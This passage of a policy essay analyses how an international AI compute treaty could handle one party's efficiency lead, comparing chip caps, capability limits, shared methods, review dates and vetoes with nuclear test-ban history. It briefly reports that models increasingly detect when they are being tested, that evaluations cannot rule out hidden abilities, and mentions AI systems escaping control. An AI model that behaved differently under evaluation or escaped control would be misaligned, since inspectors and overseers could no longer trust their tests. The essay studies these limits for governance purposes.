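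Negotiators could reduce the danger by making the follower's extra chips easy to take away. Kokotajlo's plan would put new data centres in third countries or fit them with switches that let the rival disable them. The follower could use its extra chips there until its methods improved. But someone would still have to measure that improvement, and the follower would have an incentive to hide it.

### Limiting what the models can do

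A limit on models' abilities would make both parties stop at the same level, however many chips they needed to reach it. The more efficient party would keep a cost advantage, but it could not lawfully build a more capable model. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November takes this general approach. MIRI's draft also says such a limit would be preferable, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a new model will be able to do.

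The test ban is simpler to verify because seismometers in other countries can detect all but very small explosions. Its negotiators did not try to limit the quality of warheads. An AI model's capabilities are more like the quality of a warhead than the size of an explosion.

Current evaluations can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a little more training might bring out an ability the tests missed. Scher reports that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them. Inspectors also need access to a model to evaluate it, so they could not evaluate a secret one.

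Retained know-how could still matter under a treaty that relied on evaluations to limit AI models. A developer that was especially good at drawing out hidden abilities could submit a model that passed every test and then improve it after the inspectors had left. Evaluations may also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects them as the main limit.

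They propose using evaluations to adjust a limit on training compute instead. If a developer reached a known level of performance with less compute than before, regulators would lower the limit, leaving a wide margin because the tests are imprecise. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP because regulators think the models developers can train with that much compute are safe. If the leader then found a way to get the same result with half as much, regulators would cut the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The leader could still reach the permitted level of performance, but a follower using the old method could not. Regulators who lower the limit this way should also give the follower the new method.

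Evaluations could also trigger inspections. If a model's scores rose sharply and its developer could not explain why, inspectors would have good reason to examine the developer's code and chips.

### Setting a date to reconsider

Negotiators may be unable to agree on how large the leader's advantage is or how long it will last. They could leave the question open and set a date to revisit it. A less experienced party might accept an imperfect bargain more readily if it knew the bargain would not last forever.

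Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the computing limit, covering catastrophic misuse, harm to society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. MIRI's draft has no end date but provides for a review conference every three years.

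A simple expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents. But Finke gives it a low grade for accuracy, the quality he considers most important, because the date would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. He rates conditions based on safety progress high on accuracy but low on precedent, because none of the treaties he surveys sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement.

A treaty deadline can give weaker parties bargaining power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, which let states without nuclear weapons obtain a promise of a test ban in exchange for extending it. The CTBT has no end date. It has also never taken effect, so India could not have used a review to argue its case even if it had joined.

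An end date would also give developers something to prepare for. If a treaty capped only chips and efficiency tripled every year, developers would get 243 times as much from the same hardware after five years. They could save their best ideas until the cap ended. The party with more researchers would probably save more ideas, so an expiry date meant to reassure the follower might start a race that the leader was better prepared to win.

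Five years may also be too long to wait. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months during a pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up and the less time the other has to respond. In his example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the burden of enough monitoring to prevent cheating outweighs what either country gains from the agreement.

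Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries verifiably carry out safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Both periods end before the draft's first review at month 36. A real chip cap would stop or slow the hardware growth that drives Gan's result, but better methods would shorten the response time just as hardware growth does. Annual reviews of how quickly inspectors could catch each party cheating would therefore make more sense than a single review after several years.

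Withdrawal terms also matter. Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The shorter notice might reassure a follower that it could get out of a bad bargain, but the leader could leave just as quickly and would keep its better methods.

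### Which terms work together?

| Term | Effect on the leader's advantage | Main cost or risk | Experience with nuclear treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict research | Stops most growth, but preserves the lead of existing models | Wide powers over science; small experiments are hard to find | Attempts to ban simulation failed |
| Share methods | Reduces it | Follower can break out faster | States shared mostly with allies |
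| Give the follower more chips | Offsets it until the method leaks | Follower may end up well ahead | France and China tested more before the ban |
| Limit ability | Makes it matter less in lawful training | Tests cannot prove that a model is unable to do something | The CTBT limits explosions, not the quality of weapons |
| Set a review or expiry date | Lets the parties correct it later | Developers save up methods for the end | A deadline helped to win the promise of a test ban |

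Sharing methods conflicts with giving the follower more chips, because it removes the reason for the extra chips, and doing both would put the follower ahead. Research restrictions fit well with shared methods, because a list of approved methods that came with working code would bring everyone's lawful training to about the same standard and keep it there. Regulators could then use evaluations to check whether the computing limit was still low enough, and adjust it at frequent reviews.

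That combination looks more promising than extra chips, which depend on a measurement that both sides would want to distort. But the leader would still have its older models and unlisted methods. It might also refuse to disclose enough to make the list useful, especially if it expected the agreement to collapse.

### A rush before the cap, and vetoes after it

Once governments announced a cap, developers would have a strong reason to train as much as possible before it took effect. France and China similarly carried out their last nuclear tests shortly before the test-ban treaty opened for signature. The incentive could be stronger in AI, because a training run produces a usable model as well as knowledge. At baseline efficiency, 100,000 H100s could complete six consecutive runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each in the time between the start of the test-ban talks and the treaty's opening for signature.

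MIRI's draft would let developers keep using models trained before the treaty took effect, and would limit only how much further they could train them. Negotiators could discourage a rush to train models before then by setting a cut-off date in the past and placing stricter limits on any model trained after it. A general promise of restraint would probably not be enough, since China tested a nuclear device only days after the nuclear powers made such a promise in 1995.

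Negotiators would also have to decide which states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Article XIV of the CTBT requires ratification by 44 named states, which lets India block a treaty it considers unfair. The draft mentions its entry into force, but no article specifies which states, or how many, must ratify it first. A chip agreement would achieve little without both the United States and China, so either could stop it by staying out. Requiring any other state's ratification would give that state the same power.

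After the agreement took effect, the United States and China would hold the vetoes. They would be the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council, and each could block amendments and overrule the technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could act alone to change the computing limits, but only for 30 days. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would also need both countries' approval, so each could refuse one on its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence services to check on the other.

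China would probably be the less efficient party, and these rules would give it far more influence than India had in the test-ban talks. For example, it could refuse to relax the limits until the United States disclosed more of its methods. India and every other state outside the Council could suggest amendments and attend the reviews, but the Council could ignore their suggestions and change the agreement without their consent. These states could fairly complain, as India did in 1996, that a few powerful countries had written the rules to suit themselves.

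The draft requires written approval from both countries' inspectors for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which gives China and the United States each a veto over the other's lawful work. An aggrieved state also has a veto under the CTBT, since it can keep the treaty from taking effect. Under the draft, either government could halt permitted AI development over an unrelated grievance without leaving the agreement.
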